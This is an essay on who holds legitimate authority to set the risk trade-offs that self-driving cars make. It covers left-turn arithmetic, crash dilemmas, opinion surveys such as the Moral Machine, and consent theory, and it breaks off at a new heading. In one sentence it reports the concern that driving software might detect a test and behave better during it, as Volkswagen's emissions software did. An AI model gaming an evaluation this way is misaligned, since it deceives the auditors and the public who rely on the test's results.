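# Human agency and legitimate authority in deciding how self-driving cars trade off risks to life

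## What is being decided, and why is it a question of authority?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. The people who build the software settle much of the car's behaviour in advance: how large a gap in traffic it needs before it pulls out, how much room it leaves a cyclist, how fast it approaches a crosswalk. Every such choice spreads some risk of death or injury among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. Engineers and philosophers have argued for over a decade about which choices are right. Who has the right to make them is a separate question for political philosophy, which studies how people who disagree can live under common rules.

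In his 2020 column *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, the Syracuse University philosopher Johannes Himmelreich examines that question using the example of an unprotected left turn. The car crosses oncoming traffic on an ordinary green light, with no arrow to hold the other cars back. One driver making one such turn runs a negligible risk. But when a company writes the rule for a large fleet, the small risks add up to a number of injuries that it can roughly predict. The company could avoid them by sending its cars round the block, but trips would take longer. Himmelreich describes this as a trade-off between safety and mobility, and finds the same trade-off in merging onto a highway, driving through crosswalks with poor visibility and taking a short cut past a school.

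### The arithmetic of a left turn

Suppose, using invented figures, that one unprotected left turn in 10 million ends in an injury and that a fleet makes 2 million such turns a day. That comes to 730 million turns and 73 injuries a year. A private motorist who made ten of these turns every day would average one injury about every 2,700 years.

Suppose that a detour takes one minute and adds no risk. If the company forbids left turns, it prevents all 73 injuries but adds 730 million minutes of travel time. That is 10 million minutes, or about 19 years, for each injury prevented.

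Whether that is a good bargain depends on what an injury and an hour are worth. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites US Department of Transportation values from 2015, which are used here for illustration: $9.4 million to prevent one death and $13.30 for each hour of a traveller's time. With one person in each car, 19 years of travel time comes to about $2.2 million, so the detour is cheap if the typical left-turn injury is fatal and expensive if it is a bruise. Two people in each car double the price. An empty car wastes no passenger's time, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in California, drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. A company could reasonably send its empty cars on the detour and let cars with passengers turn left.

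The weak point is the assumption that the detour is risk-free. If *p* is the risk of injury in one left turn, *r* is the risk of injury in one detour and *t* is the number of minutes the detour takes, then the travel time spent per injury avoided is *t* / (*p* − *r*), which grows quickly as *r* approaches *p*.

| Risk of injury in one detour | Effect on injuries per year | Travel time per injury avoided |
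|---|---|---|
| None | 73 fewer | 19 years |
| 1 in 20 million | 36.5 fewer | 38 years |
| 1 in 12.5 million | 14.6 fewer | 95 years |
| 1 in 10 million | No change | Time lost for nothing |
| 1 in 8 million | About 18 more | Time lost and people hurt |

Real detours carry risk. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of them and driving straight ahead in 65. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and finds that another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48. Both counts make it implausible that *r* is zero, but they can't be used to calculate it because they don't show how much time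 the cars spent stopped or going straight. A detour would also change who bears the risk. Oncoming drivers at the junction would face less, while people on the side streets would meet cars that would not otherwise have come past, so the danger on one street could rise even if the total fell.

The hypothetical fleet is far larger than any now driving in California. Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day there in September 2026, according to Hubbard's figures. If each ride included one unprotected left turn, the hypothetical injury rate would produce about two injuries a year. A company could easily overlook a problem that small, and the rule it happened to be using would still be in place when the fleet grew.

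### A company that stopped turning left

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, faced this choice. On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn while another car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the junction. The other car went straight and struck the Cruise car's rear side. The crash hurt two people (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*).

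Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank the area where its cars could drive. It installed new software on July 6 and then gradually brought the turns back. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A rate based on one event is highly uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

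Cruise, a private company, adopted the strictest possible rule on left turns for every car it ran, and began to relax it some weeks later. It described the suspension of these turns as a precaution under its own safety practices. An earlier version of the recall filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), explains that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed partly in deference to the agency. Cruise called the report voluntary, but Shepardson reports that NHTSA said the law required it. Both agreed that the report should be filed, but they disagreed about whether Cruise was obliged to file it, which is a disagreement about authority.

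### Everyday trade-offs and crash dilemmas

A left turn is an everyday trade-off, a routine driving choice that carries a small risk each time but causes deaths or injuries when repeated across a fleet. Public discussion has focused more on crash dilemmas, in which harm is unavoidable and the car's action affects who suffers it. In a typical one, a car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Philosophers call these trolley cases, after Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about a runaway tram.

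Himmelreich argued in 2018 that everyday cases deserve more attention. He had joined engineers at Stanford expecting to discuss whose life a car should save, but found them spending their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* explains that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot be sure of missing a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow for practical travel, so somebody has to choose a speed. Human drivers do this by feel, but software needs more definite instructions, and the engineers' choice then governs every car that runs it. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because people drive unfairly as well as badly. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed waiting black pedestrians as white ones.

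He also had doubts about crash dilemmas themselves. They require a car that cannot avoid a collision but can still control whom it hits. A car moving slowly enough to have that control can probably stop, and at speeds where someone is certain to die, the software may have too little control left to determine who. Crash dilemmas also fix the outcomes in advance, whereas driving software works with probabilities. Finally, they suit cars that follow explicit rules, but much current software learns its behaviour without such rules.

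In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling addresses these objections one by one. He grants for the sake of argument that crash dilemmas never happen, but argues that they can still be informative, just as the ideal gas law tells us something about real gases even though ideal gases do not exist. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming the rider. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling assumes that braking instead is permissible, and concludes that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. If so, the difference presumably matters in ordinary driving too. Such judgments are needed even under uncertainty, because nobody can weigh risky outcomes without first deciding what makes an outcome bad.

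This is a good defence of using crash dilemmas to find out which considerations count. It helps much less in deciding how many minutes of travel an injury is worth, or how fast to approach a crosswalk. A company must make both choices before it puts a car on the road.

The Cruise crash also suggests that routine driving and crash dilemmas are not sharply distinct. During a routine turn, the software had to choose between two possible collisions, and it based its choice on a wrong guess about another driver. That choice was close to a crash dilemma, except that the outcomes were uncertain.

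Many everyday trade-offs involve no visible danger. Goodall discusses a patent for a car travelling between a large truck and a small car on a freeway. To keep the expected harm low, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Nobody on the road would notice. Over millions of miles, though, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and none of them would have agreed to the exchange. Another patent, from Google, shows how software might weigh such risks. A car waiting behind a truck considers changing lanes to get a better view of the traffic light. The inventors score how bad each possible result would be (100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for a collision with an oncoming vehicle, 10 for losing the current camera view) and multiply the score by the result's probability. A 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 10% chance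 of losing the view therefore count equally, each adding a penalty of 1. Goodall stresses that the numbers are only examples, but someone would still have to choose the numbers for a working system of this type.

Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that engineers cannot avoid the ethical questions with simple rules such as "hitting the brakes", because self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it. Even a cautious action, such as braking hard to protect a pedestrian ahead, endangers the motorcyclist behind.

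### Who is in charge of the car

Who makes these choices depends partly on the type of system. In a supervised system, software drives the car, but a human must monitor the software and remains the legal driver. A driverless system needs no human to watch the road.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known supervised system. It changes lanes and makes turns by itself, but TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* classes it as driver assistance and notes that the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the software could do, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. The driver of such a car can veto a manoeuvre, for example by braking if she dislikes the gap the software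 is about to take. But she did not choose the rule the software uses to select gaps, and her veto works only if she is paying attention and has time to use it. NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights with the system on, including whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that investigators have not confirmed that the software was driving. The California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. The company can also be held responsible. Osmonbekov notes that in 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million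 after finding Autopilot, its more basic system, partly responsible for a fatal crash.

A passenger in a driverless Waymo has no comparable part in the driving. Waymo's remote staff can give the car information and suggestions, but according to the company, the automated system keeps control throughout. Lawmakers have therefore had to make someone else answerable for the car's conduct. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news article on American robotaxis, describes how two states have done this. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to record a driverless car's traffic violation in a notice that the manufacturer must pass to the state's motor vehicle department. Texas holds the vehicle's owner or the permit holder responsible. Both laws establish who must answer for a violation after it happens, but they do not settle who should choose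 the car's driving rules beforehand, and most everyday trade-offs break no traffic law.

### Agreement does not confer authority

In a 2020 column, Himmelreich claims that the debate has treated a political problem as a purely moral one, and names three concerns that this approach leaves out.

Reasonable pluralism is lasting disagreement about values among people who all reason in good faith. A nurse who is often late for her shift and a cyclist once knocked down by a turning car may read the same injury figures and disagree about whether a minute's delay is worth the added safety. They can disagree without either being ignorant or selfish, because the evidence is complicated and they have learned different things from experience.

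Another consideration is individual agency. Himmelreich holds that people should be free, within limits, to decide for themselves, even when others think they are wrong. He suggests that passengers might set some of the driving parameters of their own cars.

His remaining concern is legitimate authority, which he illustrates with eating meat. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong, it would still be an open question whether anyone should regulate it. Perhaps people should be free to do this particular wrong. If it should be regulated, perhaps only a government may do so, and a private company that tried would be overstepping. Similarly, if everyone agreed that left turns at busy junctions are not worth the injuries, that would be a reason to avoid them, but it would not show that a carmaker may forbid them to the people who own its cars, or that a city may forbid them to everybody.

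The claim that a robotaxi company needs some authority for what it does is strongest on behalf of people outside the car. A restaurant that stops serving meat does not regulate anyone's diet, and a robotaxi company that stops turning left can likewise say that it has only changed its product. Passengers who object can ride with another company. But when the company brings left turns back, it puts oncoming drivers at risk, and they are not customers who can switch to a competitor.

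Keeling resists the move from morality to politics. He grants that society must broadly accept a solution but denies that this is enough, since a society might agree on immoral rules and there would then be a moral reason to reject them. He adds that most people see nothing odd in laws that rest partly on moral grounds, such as those against theft and murder. Both points seem right, and Himmelreich can accept them, because he asks for political philosophy in addition to moral philosophy. Moral argument can rule out some ways of programming a car, whoever proposes them, but it may not settle who gets to choose among the rest.

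Agency is a person's capacity and standing to make and act on their own decisions, including decisions that others think are mistaken. A driver exercises agency when she takes side streets three blocks out of her way because left turns frighten her, even if those streets are more dangerous.

Authority is the claimed right to make decisions that others are bound to follow. A city that puts up a no-left-turn sign claims authority over every driver who reaches the junction, even one who can see that the road is empty. Authority differs from control. A robotaxi that never turns left controls its passenger's route whether or not anyone claims the right to choose it.

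Legitimacy is what makes a claim to authority justified, whether or not people believe it is. If an elected council lowers the speed limit on a street after proper notice and a vote, and such a vote does give it the right to do so, the limit is legitimate even if most drivers there believe the council overstepped. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy comes from consent, fair procedure or good results.

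Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a decision, that the decider had the right to make it. If a resident bolts a home-made no-left-turn sign to a pole and drivers obey it because they think the city put it there, the sign has perceived legitimacy but no actual legitimacy. A passenger in a self-driving car could likewise mistakenly believe that the law forbids a turn when an engineer had decided to leave it out of the software.

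## Can a moral theory or an opinion survey settle how the cars should drive?

Himmelreich argues that moral theory and social science both have a role in deciding how self-driving cars should drive, but that neither can settle the matter. On this view, a company choosing a rule for left turns can't avoid the question of authority by working out which rule is morally correct or by asking people which rule they want.

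### What a correct theory would leave open

The version of utilitarianism that Himmelreich considers requires maximising overall happiness. He thinks it would probably recommend left turns, assuming that faster trips add more happiness than the injuries take away. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes a different approach by the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks what rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. His answer is "maximin", the rule that makes the worst outcome as mild as possible.

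These theories can disagree about a single manoeuvre. Suppose a car can either swerve, which gives its passenger a 50% chance of dying, or brake in its lane, which gives each of three pedestrians a 30% chance. Swerving leads to 0.5 expected deaths and braking to 0.9, so a car that minimises expected deaths swerves. A car that applies maximin to each person's risk minimises the highest risk that any one person faces. That risk is 50% if the car swerves and 30% if it brakes, so the car brakes.

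If someone proved one of these theories correct, everyone would have a reason to want cars that follow it, but the proof would not oblige anyone to obey the person who found it. Similarly, a passenger has no right to grab the wheel just because she is right that the driver has picked the worse road. Himmelreich's point about individual agency would therefore still hold.

There are exceptions, such as when a passenger grabs the wheel because the driver is about to hit a child. She needs no vote or office to do so, because the harm is imminent and no reasonable person disputes that it is a harm. A left-turn rule is different because people disagree about how many minutes of delay to others are justified to prevent an injury. If being right were enough to confer authority, every company that sincerely believed its own theory would claim authority. The companies would need some way to decide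 between their claims, and a theory they dispute cannot provide one.

A utilitarian could reply that a complete moral theory also covers who should give orders, namely whoever would produce the best results. That would answer the question of authority, but only by adding a political philosophy to the theory, and people disagree about that philosophy as much as about the rest of the theory.

### People approve of cars they would not buy

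Surveys look more promising, since they at least consult the people who will live with the result. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* is an annotated reprint of a 2016 paper by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. They ran six online studies in 2015 with 1,928 US residents. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

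In the first study (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of pedestrians saved mattered a good deal. In a second study (451 people), average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and to rate out of 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car. With a family member on board, the median was 19 for a car that would minimise deaths and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

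Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this a social dilemma. People would like everyone else's car to minimise deaths but are tempted to ride in one that puts its passengers first. Governments often deal with such problems by making a rule for everyone, such as requiring vaccination before a child starts school. But in a study of 376 people, average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers stayed below the midpoint of a 100-point scale, even when the car would save ten lives. In the last study (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law that puts off buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan add that these results come from the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

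So the same kind of people gave different answers as moral judges, as customers and as citizens who would be subject to a law. A carmaker could cite the study in support of either design. To base a decision on it, somebody would have to say which answer counts. Researchers could survey people about that too, but somebody would then have to say why the new survey's answer counts. Himmelreich similarly argues that social science is good at finding and measuring disagreement, but that how to resolve it is another moral question on which people disagree.

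### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) later ran a much larger survey, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment*, on a website that they opened in June 2016 and hoped would go viral. Instead of drawing a sample, they let anyone who came across the site take part, eventually in ten languages. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

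Each visitor saw pairs of pictures of a self-driving car that could not save everyone. In one example the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of victims. The software also varied who was in the car, who was crossing legally, and whom the car would spare by staying on course.

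The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. The figure for age was 0.49, meaning that young characters were 49 percentage points more likely than old ones to survive. In a straight choice between the two, that means about three decisions in four spared the young. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine figures. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The preferences for law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers and for high-status people over low-status people were both 0.35. The rest were weak: fit people over unfit (0.16), women over men (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course over swerving (0.06).

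These preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is mostly Latin America and places with French influence. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. In a separate survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Japanese respondents were much keener than British ones to put pedestrians first.

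*The Relativistic Car* considers whether a carmaker should sell different software in Tokyo and Bogotá if people there disagree about how cars should drive. The answer depends on a dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. On a relativist view, an action can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another, so different software for each country might be right. On a universalist view, the same action is right for both or wrong for both, so one of the two cultures is mistaken. Survey data cannot show which view is true. Relativism also does not help a person in Tokyo who disagrees with most of her neighbours but has to cross the same streets.

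The sample is a further problem. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected and may not match any country's population, although they think the sample resembles the tech-savvy people likely to adopt the cars early. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries, so a simple worldwide average would barely reflect the smaller samples. Like other crash dilemmas, the scenarios fixed the outcomes in advance, and they also assumed that the car could identify everyone exactly.

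### A different question, a different answer

The deepest difficulty is that the wording of a question affects the result, and a representative sample would not have fixed that. The Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill, with no option to treat everybody alike.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom cars should save, while the other could also choose equal treatment. In the first group, 87.7% said that cars should save women over men, but 97.9% of the second group chose to treat them equally. For age, 96.1% of the first group favoured children over the elderly, while 77.3% of the second chose equal treatment.

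Awad's team replied that the wording had favored the equal-treatment option. Two of the options mentioned killing people, while the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. They pointed out that the same policy could have been described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had also run a second study with a less attractive wording, and support for equality on age fell to 61.1%, still a majority.

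The team also published new data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 users had set a slider for each preference, with the middle meaning equality. The preference for the young remained strong. The preference for high-status people, which had been fairly strong in the decisions, disappeared, and equality became the most common setting. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the sliders understate the demand for equality, because each one started at a position the software had estimated from the user's own decisions, and people may not like to contradict themselves.

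Paulo and colleagues also ask what people who chose "equality" meant by it. They could have meant that the car should ignore age and sex, or that it should choose at random whom to kill. Random choice would often kill the larger group, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to save fewer people.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best result. The Moral Machine could not record this answer either, because visitors could choose to stay in lane but not to stop. If its results governed real cars, the people who wrote the questions would hold a large share of the power without anyone having given it to them.

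### From survey answers to a driving rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that would let survey results govern a car. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes the system, which used answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. They intended it as a last resort, for when the car had no technical way to avoid a dilemma and the law did not settle it. The system works in four steps.

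1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine data contain 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 per person.
2. Software builds a model of each person. It describes every outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male executives who die and whether the victims were crossing legally. It then looks for the set of weights, one per feature, that makes the person's actual answers most probable.
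3. The software averages the weights of all the people, feature by feature. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. When the car meets a dilemma, it multiplies the features of each possible outcome by the average weights, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest score.

The second step allows for people being inconsistent. If *β* is a person's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, then in the model the probability that she prefers *x* to *z* is Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two outcomes have equal scores, 84% when *x* scores one point more, and 99.9% when *x* scores three points more.

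In an invented example with only two features, a car can swerve and kill its one passenger, or go straight and kill two pedestrians. The software has used the answers of Ruth, Omar and Dale to calculate how many points each of them takes off for every death.

| Voter | Points off per passenger | Points off per pedestrian | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
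| Ruth | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 | Swerve |
| Omar | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Go straight |
| Dale | 4 | 1.5 | −4 | −3 | Go straight |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.5 | −2.67 | −3 | Swerve |

The car swerves, although two of the three voters wanted it to go straight. The software averages the voters' weights, and Ruth prefers swerving by three points, while Omar and Dale each prefer going straight by only one.

The software inferred the size of Ruth's weights from how consistently she answered. The survey didn't ask how much she cared, so her larger weights don't necessarily show that she cared more than Omar and Dale. If they hesitated and sometimes clicked the other way, they lost influence, whereas an election counts a hesitant voter's ballot the same as any other.

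Noothigattu and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule this out. Under their model, the outcome with the highest score is also a winner under many common voting rules, including simple plurality. But the proof applies to the votes the *averaged* model predicts. In the example, that model predicts 63% support for swerving, while the three separate models predict 44%.

The researchers checked how often this kind of mismatch happens. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a combination of the separate models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. So cases like Ruth's are rare in their data. But the test only compares the averaged model with other models, and the researchers say they do not know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas. They also accept that 14 answers may be too few to model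 a person accurately, which seems plausible when there are 23 features to weigh.

### Would this be democratic?

The system has a weak claim to democratic authority, even though it is a little like an election in that it uses votes from a very large number of people and gives none of them a special position.

The visitors did not know that they were making a rule. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the website was originally meant to show how people make these decisions, and that their own work began when they realised that the answers could also be used to automate those decisions. This matters because people answer differently in different roles, as the 2016 studies found. Someone who answers 13 cartoon dilemmas has not agreed that her answers should decide whom a car kills, and people who never saw the website have had no say at all.

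The visitors also did not hear the case against their choices. At the end of a session, the site showed them how their priorities compared with the average. A visitor could learn from this that her views were unusual, but it gave her no reason to think they were wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that users may have been poorly informed or hasty, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. Random mistakes should cancel out, but averaging will not remove a prejudice that most people share. Many voters in ordinary elections are also poorly informed, but the losing side has had a chance to persuade them and can try again.

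The people affected also have no obvious way to contest the result. If a legislature adopts a bad rule, voters can replace its members, and in some countries a court can strike the rule down. If the rule is an average of a million sets of weights, voters have no one to replace. An official could improve on this by publishing the weights and repeating the survey every few years, but would need the authority to do so. The official would also have to guard against cheating, since a carmaker could pay people to favour passengers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the voting method, leaves the problem of manipulation to future research.

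Finally, the system can discriminate. Its features include separate counts of men, women, executives and elderly people, so it can learn to value some lives above others on those grounds. It would learn a preference about social status from the paired choices that most users did not express when they set the sliders. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between black and white victims. The results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wanted racist cars. The researchers, not the voters, made the sensible moral decision to leave race out.

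A defender of using surveys could answer that democracies also restrict majorities, and that lawmakers could forbid the software to consider sex or status. Noothigattu and colleagues want to add legal and ethical principles of this kind over time. Such restrictions might improve the system, but they would settle some of the hardest cases, and their authority would have to come from somewhere other than the survey.

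The method is more convincing on a smaller scale. Some of the same researchers helped to apply it at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them compared up to 100 pairs, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew the charity's work and had a stake in how it shared out the food. It would be much harder to assemble such a group for a city's streets, where the people at risk include children and visitors.

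### Using the data as advice

Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, say that policymakers should not treat its data as the final word, and hope that the project will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations. In their view, a government may decide that cars should give children no priority, but it should know that most respondents disagreed, that it will have to explain itself, and that it will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. *How does the method change what we measure*, which compares virtual-reality and text-based surveys of traffic dilemmas, likewise says that such studies are not meant as a blueprint for the cars.

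This is a fair defence of the Moral Machine. It is harder to apply to the voting system, which would choose the outcome itself. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked on both projects. They and their co-authors do call the current version of the voting system a proof of concept.

Rahwan gives a fuller account of how public opinion might guide machines. He starts from the "human in the loop", such as a pilot who monitors an autopilot. That arrangement works because everyone on the plane wants the same thing. Software that drives millions of cars affects people who want different things, so he proposes putting "society in the loop". Society would have to agree on how to trade one value against another and how to divide the benefits and burdens, for example how passengers and pedestrians should share the safety gains from driverless cars.

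Rahwan sees limits to what the public can contribute. He quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought ordinary people could not know enough to make policy and should confine themselves to checking those in power. Rahwan agrees with much of this but thinks Lippmann overlooked that the public also shapes the values by which it judges the experts. *Goodness behind a wheel* belongs to a newer line of research that uses realistic traffic simulations instead of trolley cases. It describes growing interest in a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment.

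Rahwan also wants independent auditors to check whether the cars do what society agreed. An auditor could run the software through simulated traffic and see whether it shifts risk from passengers to cyclists. He wants the checks to continue on real roads because software might detect a test and perform better during it, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Auditing suits everyday trade-offs well because small shifts in risk only show up over many trips.

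In Rahwan's scheme, public input works more like comments on a proposed regulation than like a vote on each manoeuvre. That avoids most of the objections to the voting system, but it assumes that somebody has the right to make the regulation. If a city council surveys residents and then lowers a speed limit, the survey informs a decision the council already had the power to make. If a carmaker got the same answers from the same residents and programmed the same limit into its cars, the residents could still ask what gave it the right to set that limit.

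## What could give anyone legitimate authority over how the cars drive?

Philosophers have long asked what gives anyone the right to make rules for others. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to a single rule. Suppose a rule requires all self-driving cars in a country to leave five feet when they overtake a cyclist, although most now leave three. The wider gap slightly raises the risk to the car's passengers because it brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

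In this invented example, the cars overtake cyclists a billion times a year, with one passenger in each car. Overtaking at three feet injures 20 cyclists and 4 passengers a year. At five feet, it injures 8 cyclists and 7 passengers. The five-foot rule therefore spares 12 cyclists and injures 3 more passengers. For a passenger whose car overtakes 20 cyclists every day, the added risk of injury is about one in 46,000 a year.

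Marta, one of those passengers, objects. She thinks people who choose to cycle in traffic should bear the risk, and she would like her car to keep to three feet. What, if anything, obliges Marta and the company that programs her car to accept five feet?

### Does using a road count as agreeing?

The English philosopher John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, and that only their own consent can put them under political power. Few people ever swear an oath to their government, so his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) allows consent to be tacit. He argued that anyone who uses some part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its rule, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway."

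Locke's highway example applies to self-driving cars, but it supports only a limited kind of authority. His traveller agrees to obey the laws of the government whose road it is. Marta would therefore consent to the five-foot rule by using the road if a legislature had passed it, but her use of the road would give a carmaker no authority to adopt the same distance on its own initiative. The traveller's obligation also ends when she leaves, and Locke denies that obeying the laws makes her a member of the society.

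He argues separately that people who form a community must let the majority decide, because unanimous consent is next to impossible. Illness and business keep many people away from the assembly, and those who come disagree. So if Marta has joined the community, voting against the rule doesn't exempt her from it.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons doubts that most people have joined anything. *The Principle of Fair Play* divides traditional consent theory into two claims, that most citizens of reasonably just countries have a moral duty to obey the law and that all such duties come from personal consent. Simmons thinks most philosophers still accept the duty, but many reject consent as its source because the two claims together imply that most of us have deliberately consented at some point, which seems plainly false.

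Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. If the chairman of a board proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed to the move. But Simmons sets conditions, and an essay from IAPSS, a political science students' association, quotes some of them. People must know when the time for objecting ends, they must have a reasonable and fairly easy way to object, and objecting must not do them serious harm. None of these conditions is met for road users. Nobody asks them whether they object to a passing distance, and they can withhold tacit consent only by staying off the road, which could mean Marta loses her job.

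Giving people notice of a rule doesn't fix the problem. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives an example from Raz, a legal philosopher, in which a park has a sign requiring everyone who enters to follow certain rules. A visitor may read the sign and go in just to enjoy the park, without meaning to take on an obligation. Marta likewise uses the road to get to work.

*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) defends Locke by reading him as a lawyer would. On this reading, tacit consent is a reasonable presumption, rebuttable by evidence, that someone has actually consented, and express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. This is more believable than the idea that every traveller has made a silent promise, but it helps least with open dissenters, for whom authority matters most. Davis could answer that Marta has consented to the government and not to each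 of its rules, so her complaint about one rule doesn't rebut the presumption. That answer works if she votes, but if she has never tried to, the presumption rests on little more than her use of the road.

Consent is more promising for a robotaxi customer. If the app stated the passing distance before Marta booked, she could decline with one tap, and she had another way home, her booking would meet the conditions that IAPSS quotes. The five-foot rule raises the risk to passengers, so most of the people it puts at greater risk would have agreed to it, though people in oncoming cars would not have. The same argument fails for a company that wants to go back to three feet, because the added risk would fall on cyclists, who have not booked anything. A company can therefore appeal to consent more easily when it shifts risk from outsiders to its customers than when it does the reverse.

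Some philosophers replace consent with fair play, the idea that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains Simmons's objection that receiving a benefit isn't the same as accepting it. A neighbour who can't help hearing music from a street's public-address system has only received it, while one who goes out of his way to draw water from the public well has accepted the water. Marta, who rides on public roads every day, seems to have accepted their benefits more clearly than someone who merely lives beside one. But even if she owes cyclists her fair share of the burden, that doesn't determine whether her share is to give them three feet of room or five.

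### Authority as a service

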